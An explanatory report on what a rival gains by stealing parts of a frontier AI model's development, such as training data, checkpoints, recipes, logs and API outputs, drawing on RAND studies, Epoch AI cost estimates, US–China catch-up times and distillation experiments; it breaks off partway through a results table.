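# What partial theft of an AI model gives an adversary: data, code, checkpoints, logs and API outputs

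## What can be stolen short of the finished weights, and how to measure its worth

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, which set how strongly the units of an artificial neural network affect one another. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model. Partial theft means getting something short of the finished model: the text it learned from, the code and settings used to train it, an unfinished copy, the records of the work, or a large collection of its answers. Each took the developer money or time to produce, and a rival who has it may be able to save some of that money or time.

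### The stages of training and what each leaves behind

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models, so the fullest accounts come from "fully open" models, whose developers release everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, intermediate copies and training logs of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, developed at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. These models are small next to frontier systems, but their training stages come in much the same order. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

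Developers start by training small models to compare designs, data and settings, because a mistake at full size is expensive. At frontier companies, these experiments take a large share of the computing budget. They produce a recipe, which is the full set of choices that go into training a model: the mixture of data, the order of the stages, the code and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the shape of the network, the number of examples per step (batch size) and how far each step moves the weights (learning rate). Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the larger one. Experiments also leave a record of what did not work.

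The developer also has to collect and clean the training data. Ettinger and colleagues gathered about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from it. A thief could take the text, or only the proportions in which to mix it, which might fit on a page.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the network works through the mix and adjusts its weights to predict each next token better. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. At the frontier, this stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 days on at most 1,024 chips. A run that long will crash now and then, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. *OLMo* (2024), the paper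 on the first model in the series, came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, and with the complete training logs, which are the measurements recorded during the run.

Some checkpoints contain only the weights, while others contain the full training state, including the running values kept by the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Another team can use a full state to resume training where it stopped. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of open research models, includes 386 full states from which anyone can resume training.

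Post-training is everything the developer does next to make the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks and receives a reward for success. RL needs environments, which pair a task with a way to check the result, such as a programming problem with automatic tests. Between the two, Olmo 3 had another step that used pairs of better and worse answers, and its post-training took about nine days in total. Developers also save checkpoints during post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists checkpoints for six stages from pretraining to RL. A stolen "checkpoint" could therefore be a half-trained text predictor or a model a few days short of release.

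Finally, the company deploys the model, usually behind an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The answers a customer collects are API outputs. The company also keeps conversation logs, which record what its users asked and what the model replied. No single customer can see these logs.

API outputs matter because of distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, which often breaks the provider's terms of use. A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activity or on the probabilities the teacher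 assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text, but an outsider often sees only the tokens the teacher wrote. Providers usually also obscure the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

Some of these items a thief can run, some a thief can train on, and some a thief can only read.

| Item | What a holder can do with it | What the holder still lacks |
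|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train a model on it | Code, settings, computing power |
| RL environments | Train an existing model on the tasks | A good base model, computing power |
| Code and hyperparameters | Repeat the training procedure | Data, computing power, engineers who understand the code |
| Checkpoint | Run it as it is, or train it further | The remaining stages |
| Training logs | Plan a run, recognise faults early | Everything that a run needs |
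| Conversation logs | Train on them, learn what users want | A good base model |
| API outputs | Train a student on them | A good base model, the teacher's probabilities, often its reasoning |

### The baseline: a thief with all the weights

A thief who has a model's finished weights needs little else to use it, which is the main reason RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, centred its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them. The weights are the product of all the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that go into training a frontier model. To run the model, the thief also needs enough computing power and the architecture (the structure of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, reportedly cost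 $78 million.

RAND's second, more practical reason for focusing on weights was that they are comparatively easy to guard. They fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. Because RAND chose weights partly for what a company can protect, its choice doesn't show that the other assets are worth little to a thief.

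### Algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) covers some of what can be stolen short of the finished weights. It draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. It defines algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The definition includes both the idea and its practical implementation.

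Insights fall into three groups, according to where in a model's life they apply. Pretraining and training-time insights include new architectures, better training algorithms, data-filtering methods, and scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward based on people's preferences between answers, and cheaper fine-tuning methods that change only a small number of weights. Inference and deployment insights make a trained model cheaper to run or better at its tasks. They include storing the weights at lower numerical precision and building scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools.

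The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and public knowledge. The method used to clean a collection of text counts as an insight, but the text itself does not. Checkpoints are sets of weights, so they don't count either, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Of the items in the table, code, hyperparameters and logs are the most likely to contain insights, and API outputs occasionally reveal one.

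Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties, four of which affect how hard an insight is to protect. Size is how much information the insight contains. A tuning trick fits in a sentence, while a full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. Medium is where it is stored, whether in code, documents, chat messages or only someone's memory. Observability is how much of it an outsider can infer from the model's behaviour.

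A hypothetical case in the same work shows how quickly these can change. A company has a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than its competitors need. A researcher on another team asks about it, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. The researcher then downloads it to her laptop. The recipe's size hasn't changed, but everyone in the channel now has access to it, and the medium now includes a commercial messaging service and a laptop.

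The other two properties determine what an insight is worth to whoever takes it. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful, which can be weeks or years. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's value and its size, so a valuable insight may be small and hard to guard. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked in casual conversation.

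### Immediate and reusable advantage

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give the thief a capability to deploy immediately, without further research, while a stolen insight gives a different kind of benefit, which they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another. In their example, a rival that learned RLHF before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more usable.

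A training recipe, however, is worth something only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Someone without these might still sell it to a better-equipped buyer or use it to fix one particular weakness. The same recipe can therefore be worth a great deal to a large AI company and almost nothing to a criminal group, whereas both could run stolen weights if they could pay for the chips.

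This seems right, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Stolen weights are reusable too. The thief can fine-tune them or use them as a teacher for training other models, with access to every output probability, which is much more than an API customer gets. A late checkpoint falls in between, since it runs immediately and also saves its holder most of a pretraining run. An insight's advantage also doesn't compound forever. If competitors discover the technique two months later, it improves their later models as well as the thief's, so the thief gained only a two-month lead from it.

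### Three measures of what a theft is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not quantify the impact of any particular theft. Anyone who wants to do so must first choose a unit. Three are in common use, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Replication time is the calendar time a rival needs to match a given model's capability. By this measure, a theft is worth the time it saves the rival. This is the measure that matters to a government worried about losing a lead, but it is also the hardest to observe, because no one can see how long the same rival would take both with and without the stolen item.

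Savings in computing power or money are easier to estimate, and they need not match the time saved. To choose a learning rate for SFT, Ettinger and colleagues ran four candidates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A thief who already knew the winner could skip three of the four runs. At their figure of $2 per chip-hour, that would save about $55,000 but almost no calendar time, because the runs were simultaneous. Knowing how to keep RL stable would have done the opposite, saving calendar time but little money. The final RL runs took about five days, at least one of which went to stability problems, and each day lost there delays the whole project by a day.

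The same accounts show that a rival who stole the data, the code and every setting would still have to carry out most of the training run. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, about 56 days passed from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. Those figures cover the execution of a recipe that Ettinger and colleagues already had, but not the research that produced it. The theft could spare the rival that research.

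Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a secret technique that halves the requirement is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary algorithmic progress. This rough conversion of computing power into time works best for a rival who is short of chips, because one with chips to spare could make up for the missing technique by using more of them.

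The third measure, the capability gap recovered, comes from experiments on distillation. It is the share of the distance between an untreated student and the target model that the student covers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{target} - \text{student before}}$$

Suppose a rival's model scores 40 on a test and the target model scores 80. After the rival trains on stolen material, its model scores 56. It has gained 16 of the 40 points that separated the two models, or 40% of the gap. On this measure, 0% means no gain, 100% means the rival's model matches the target, and anything above 100% means it surpasses the target. The measure has several names. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) call it "gap recovery" in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, and *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*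 (2026) calls the same fraction "distillation effectiveness".

Researchers like it because it puts different tests and pairs of models on one scale, and an experiment can produce it in days. For several reasons, 40% recovered does not mean 40% of the development time saved.

The percentage depends heavily on the student's starting score. A rival that goes from 70 to 76 against the same target of 80 recovers 60% of its gap by gaining six points, while the rival in the example above gained 16 points and recovered 40%. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the student's starting score is close to the teacher's.

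It also depends on what the test measures. Chaganti distilled a model of 8 billion weights into one of 0.6 billion that summarises and labels news articles. The student recovered 58% of the gap in summary quality overall, but results on individual criteria ranged from 92% for getting the length right to 12% for being faithful to the article. This is one small study with AI models as judges, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight, but it is believable that the student learned the visible form of a good summary much more readily than its accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap" in AI generally, in which test performance tends to overstate practical usefulness. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign actors of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, but acknowledged that the copies fall short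 of the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported.

Fu and colleagues trained a student model of 1.5 billion weights using a teacher of the same size and family that had further training in mathematics. The student wrote its own attempts at problems, and the researchers used the teacher's probabilities to correct it at each token. Training repeatedly on a single mathematics question raised the student's average score on three mathematics tests to 68.5, closing 69% of the gap to the teacher. Training on the full set of about 17,000 questions raised the score to 69.8 at the same point in training.

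The student already had most of the relevant ability, and its gap to the teacher was narrow, about a dozen points judging by the reported ratios, so closing two thirds of that gap with one question does not mean the question contains two thirds of the work of building the teacher. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which someone collecting answers through an API may not have. How the single question compares with the full dataset also depends on the length of training, since it gave 87% of the full dataset's gain after 300 steps but 72% after 1,000.

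The ratio also doesn't account for what the rival could have done without the theft. If the model that went from 40 to 56 could have reached 56 within a month on public data, the theft saved at most a month, whatever the percentage. The remaining 24 points might take a year. The ratio gives equal weight to points that are easy to gain and points that nobody outside the target company knows how to gain.

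The share of the gap recovered can also understate what stolen material is worth. Training logs and records of failed experiments recover 0% of the gap on the day of the theft, because reading them doesn't change any model's score. But they could save a rival three months of work on an approach that the target company has already tried and abandoned.

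## What development budgets and catch-up times show

AI companies spend most of their research and development computing budget on work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. The money goes to experiments (including failed ones), generated training data, basic research and models that are never released. A thief who learned the results could skip some of this work, so its share of the budget puts a rough ceiling on the money that partial theft can save. Similarly, the time rivals have needed to match leading models without any known theft of weights puts a rough ceiling on the time it can save.

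### How the money divides

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of R&D computing spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) are Chinese companies with far smaller budgets than OpenAI.

The spending totals are more reliable than the other half of the calculation. MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending over about a year, $141 million and $216 million respectively. OpenAI's total for 2024, $5 billion, is less certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but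 the research figure was one year's instalment of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

Companies rarely publish what a final run cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

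Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. They assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 needed roughly 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the run was all pretraining, it cost about $10 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The ends of the two ranges give $5 million to $25 million, not counting uncertainty about the number of operations.

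For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch had better evidence about the chips used than about the number of computing operations. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of about $400 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the half billion dollars that OpenAI spent on final training runs.

All three percentages therefore have wide error bars. MiniMax's also depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is a little too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but could not remove the experiments behind them. Still, the apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two companies may be due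 to a single model.

Research also takes a larger share of spending than of computation, because its chips often sit idle while someone debugs a failed job or sets up the next one, whereas engineers keep chips busy during a final run. If chips did half as much work per hour in research, final runs that took 10% of the money would account for about 18% of the computation. A thief who rents chips by the hour pays for idle ones too, so research's share of spending is the right one for estimating how much money the theft saves.

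### The most a thief could save

Suppose a rival wants to repeat OpenAI's final runs of 2024, at $0.5 billion, and stolen material spares it some share *s* of the other $4.5 billion. In billions of dollars, its bill is

$$0.5 + (1 - s) \times 4.5$$

| Share of other work spared | Bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | none |
| Half | $2.75 billion | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | $0.95 billion | 5.3-fold |
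| All | $0.5 billion | tenfold |

A thief saves tenfold only if they never have to run an experiment. A thief who gets half of the experimental results still pays more than half of the original bill, and one who gets 90% pays nearly twice the cost of the final runs. At Z.ai's percentage, the maximum saving is about eightfold, and at MiniMax's it is just over fourfold.

Real savings would be smaller in every row. Part of the $4.5 billion paid for basic research, later models and models that OpenAI never released, rather than for finding the recipe for that year's models. Another part paid for synthetic data (training text that other models write), which the thief would also have to steal or generate again. A rival with different chips and different data would also need to do test runs before trusting someone else's settings for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

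The comparison with $5 billion is misleading because no follower spends that much. Followers learn from papers, new hires, rumours and the leader's products. MiniMax spent $141 million in total on R&D computing, about $109 million of it on things other than final runs. Stolen research could have saved it at most that $109 million on computing in a year. A theft might also save some salary costs, but staff cost the two Chinese companies only a third to two fifths as much as R&D computing, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts.

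A stolen recipe also does not shorten the final training run. A thief with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would need two and a half to four and a half years to repeat the GPT-4.5 run, so in practice it would train a smaller model. Even if MiniMax had received all of OpenAI's secrets for free, it would have needed more than three years of its entire R&D computing budget to pay for OpenAI's final runs.

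### What a lead in algorithms is worth

Most thieves would not want to repeat the leader's runs exactly. They would use what they stole to get more out of their own chips. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a thief who obtains all the insights that put a company *L* months ahead makes its chips worth more by a factor of about

$$2^{L/8}$$

A three-month lead in insights is equivalent to having 1.3 times as many chips, a six-month lead to 1.7 times as many and a one-year lead to 2.8 times as many. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would need insights about 27 months ahead of its own to make up the difference.

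Leads that long no longer seem to exist, at least among released models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. These leads don't reflect methods alone, since a company can also get ahead by buying more chips. Still, such short leads mean that whoever steals the leader's techniques can expect other companies to reach similar results soon, with or without the same techniques.

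The eight-month figure is an average from data that end in 2023, but a rough check suggests that progress has at least not collapsed since. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released 32 months later, took a fifth as many. Kimi K2 Thinking also scores higher on the index, at 146 to GPT-4's 126, so the reduction in training computation at equal performance must be well over fivefold. The eight-month figure implies a sixteenfold reduction over those 32 months. Better algorithms don't account for the whole reduction, because Kimi K2 Thinking does more computation when it answers, and Moonshot could draw on text that other models had written.

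Insights also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. The method for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved efficiency much more than most other innovations. Someone who stole it from OpenAI in the summer of 2024, before o1 came out, would have gained far more than the formula implies, while a theft in a quarter with few new insights would have yielded less.

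Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that some innovations, including the transformer, reduce costs by a larger proportion in larger training runs. For example, a technique might cut the cost of a small run to a half and the cost of a run a hundred times larger to a quarter. If two thieves stole the same file describing it, the one with more chips would gain more. If many insights behave like this, stolen techniques are worth most to large companies and governments, and a rate of progress measured on large runs overstates what a small laboratory would gain. A thief with few chips would also find it harder to check whether a technique works at scale, because testing that takes a lot of chips.

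### How long rivals take without the weights

The clearest case of catching up is RoseTTAFold, a near-equivalent of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 that a small academic team released seven months after AlphaFold 2 became public. Both systems predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's full paper came out on the same day as the team's, so the team had worked from an outline. According to Epoch AI, they knew the network's general design but not its exact architecture, its loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or DeepMind's training tricks. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half as much computation to train. The outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the missing details were worth roughly the last ten percentage points.

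Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 17 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and one month after the full version. On the index, R1 scored 140, above the preview (136) but below the full o1 (143). No Chinese model passed o1 until Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after the full release. Epoch also repeats, with a caveat, a secondhand story that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so all these intervals slightly understate how long the followers took to catch up.

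Epoch compares such cases to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has done something, the others know it is possible and put their effort there. Releasing a product therefore reveals part of the secret, so the same stolen document is worth more before the release than after it.

Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 allow the same comparison for later models. Each row gives a leading American model and the first Chinese model to match or pass its score.

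| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 137 | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | 143 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | 147 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
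| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156 | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

No Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro (159, March 2026) by mid-August. These intervals fit Epoch AI's own calculation, based on scores up to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A typical score is uncertain by two or three points either way, which is about two months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. The difference between a five-month gap and a seven-month one may therefore be noise.

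Other evaluators' estimates are similar. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's figure compares open and closed models regardless of country, but the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

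Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with the estimates of a six-to-12-month gap that had reassured American officials. The newsletter Interconnects put the new gap at perhaps three to five months. On the index, K3 scored 157 and the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.

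The newest evidence uses a different index and concerns K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by giving K3 further post-training. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is a considerable gap given its own score of 55, recorded in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. EconoTimes also reported that, by another measure, K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model. These findings are compatible because a follower can pass one of the leaders' models while the leaders continue to improve.

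A gap in points is a poor guide to a gap in time. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, estimates from Epoch's chart that the gap between the US and China was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The frontier rose by only six points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since, so a nine-point gap used to mean 18 months and now means about eight months.

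The index measures the gap imperfectly. Developers can train towards particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If they do, the true gap is larger than the scores suggest. A single number also hides large differences between tasks. Axios reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, but The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Finally, the index mostly covers released models, while a spy inside a laboratory would be stealing from unreleased ones.

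These intervals limit how much calendar time a theft can save. If a rival would match a new model within seven months anyway, a theft on the day of release saves at most seven months. If the rival still needs three months for its own final run, a stolen recipe saves at most four, and at K3's pace it would save only a month or two. A thief can save more time by stealing while the model is still in development, which also gains the months before release, or by taking something that replaces the final run, such as a late checkpoint.

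### Whether copying makes up for a shortage of chips

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Smaller companies like these can try to invent better methods than the leader's, copy the leader's methods, or train on answers from the leader's models. Epoch doubts that inventing better methods works, because testing ideas takes chips and the richest laboratories also pay the most for talent. It guesses that training on the leader's answers makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

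Stolen insights matter most when they let followers copy methods, and Epoch gives several reasons why copying falls short. Followers that knew everything on the day of a release would still have to train a model while the leader trained its next one. In other industries, the benefit from rivals' research seems modest. One economic study found that when companies working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on other R&D computing than on final runs, so whatever they learn from others has not removed their need to experiment. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

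Theft weakens that last reason. Published papers help everyone, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold, but a stolen recipe helps only the thief until someone else discovers the same thing. The formula for algorithmic leads still supports Epoch's view, because seven months of insights give a factor of 1.8, far less than ten.

The budget figures suggest that theft would help a rival more, but the advantage would not last. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's budget could just afford OpenAI's final training runs if it never had to run an experiment. It would then have spent everything on matching last year's models and, with no money left to develop the next ones, would have to steal again.

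The results of two Chinese companies are the best evidence against Epoch's pessimism. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out, and MiniMax's M3, from June 2026, passed o3's score after about 14 months. Both companies have well under a tenth of the leaders' computing budget, but some combination of public knowledge, copying and their own engineering has kept them only about a year or less behind, at least on benchmarks. This doesn't refute Epoch's claim that such companies can't compete at the very front, but an adversary that would be satisfied with a model as good as last year's best doesn't need as many chips as the leaders have.

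The followers' spending is harder to interpret. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of training on Claude's answers on a large scale, fits that prediction at 22.6%. Z.ai's 12.3% is hardly different from OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion because they had only three companies and wide error bars. Followers may also keep experimenting because they are trying to invent something of their own, in which case high research spending is weak evidence of how much they copied.

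### Why a shrinking gap does not reveal its cause

The closeness of Chinese models does not prove that someone is stealing. SCSP, which is worried about such theft, concedes that benchmark data cannot separate a company's own progress from gains it made by training on a rival's answers. Good engineering, more chips, published research and copying could each shorten a gap, and benchmark scores would not show which had done so.

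The scores of Moonshot's K3 do little to settle how the company built it. Interconnects attributed the model to competent scaling of things everyone already works on, such as data, architecture and training environments. The Decoder took K3's weakness at software exploits as support for the White House's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. That weakness would also be unsurprising if Moonshot had put its own effort into ordinary coding.

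The ambiguity also makes the catch-up times a less reliable baseline. They come from companies with no known access to stolen weights, but those companies could query the leaders' models, hire the leaders' staff and perhaps use material whose theft nobody has noticed. If some of them did benefit from theft, a rival that stole nothing would need more than seven months to catch up, and the stolen material saved more time than the intervals suggest. The intervals can also overstate the value of theft, because a slow follower may have too few chips, and stolen documents would not have made it much faster.

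## Experiments that train one model on another's answers

Training a student model on a teacher's answers can close most of the gap between them on competition mathematics, but in other experiments the gap barely narrowed. The result depends on what the student could already do, how closely the answers match the test, and whether they include the teacher's reasoning. Most of the students were far smaller than the models a serious rival would train, so these experiments are better evidence of what a model can learn from answers than of how much a large company would gain from them.

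### How the training works

Suppose a rival has a base model of its own and a customer account with the maker of a better one. It first collects prompts, meaning the questions and tasks it wants its student to handle. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and throws out those that look wrong or garbled. Then it fine-tunes the student on what remains. This is ordinary SFT, except that the example answers come from another model. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training lowers the quantity

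$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, considering the prompt and the answer so far.

The original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed in the mid-2010s, uses the teacher's probabilities *p* as well:

$$-\sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. If the teacher gives one next token a probability of 60% and another 40%, the student learns both probabilities. API customers usually don't get them, so Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call the API version distillation, though almost everyone does.

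The first formula gives the same result as the second when averaged over many answers, so a rival can partly make up for the missing probabilities by asking each question several times. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this and every other step of the process in *OpenThoughts*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them on a student of 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 31,600 examples each time. The student learned about as much from sixteen answers to each question as from single answers to many more questions.

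The choice of questions had a large effect. With the same teacher and number of examples, the best source of coding questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Using only the two best sources beat mixing sixteen by 5 points. No method of filtering the answers clearly beat training on all of them, mistakes included, but that may not hold for larger students. On an earlier dataset, keeping only answers that passed a check lowered the 7-billion-weight student's average by 3 points but raised a 32-billion-weight student's by 2.

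A leading company's prompts may therefore be worth stealing even without the answers, because anyone can buy answers.

### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers appeared to be nearly as good as ChatGPT. The makers of one, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies, which had 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on about 50,000 conversations and 37,000 single answers already circulating online.

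Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies did no better than the original base models, and more training data didn't help. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, which they used even when they were wrong. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original base model also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did.

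On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight student scored 20 before training and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection lowered the student's score to 15. Gudibande and colleagues then had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on those raised the score to 27, closing 64% of the student's original gap with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's general ability was harder to copy than this narrow skill, which took only a few thousand targeted examples.

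Their explanation was that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already has. The broad collection was perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset, so it could not supply the knowledge the student's base model lacked. They concluded that anyone trying to catch up should build better base models, and that a company with a large lead in capability had only moderate reason to worry about imitation. But they tried only simple SFT, and the answers they used contained little of the step-by-step working that later models produce.

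### The students of DeepSeek-R1

When some companies let users see their models' reasoning traces, outsiders could train on the reasoning as well as the answers. The best-known experiment with such traces is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek trained six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while developing R1, using supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, but it trained the students on text alone, so an outsider who could see R1's full reasoning could have done the same.

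The table gives the results for the four Qwen student models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier problems. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a test of programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
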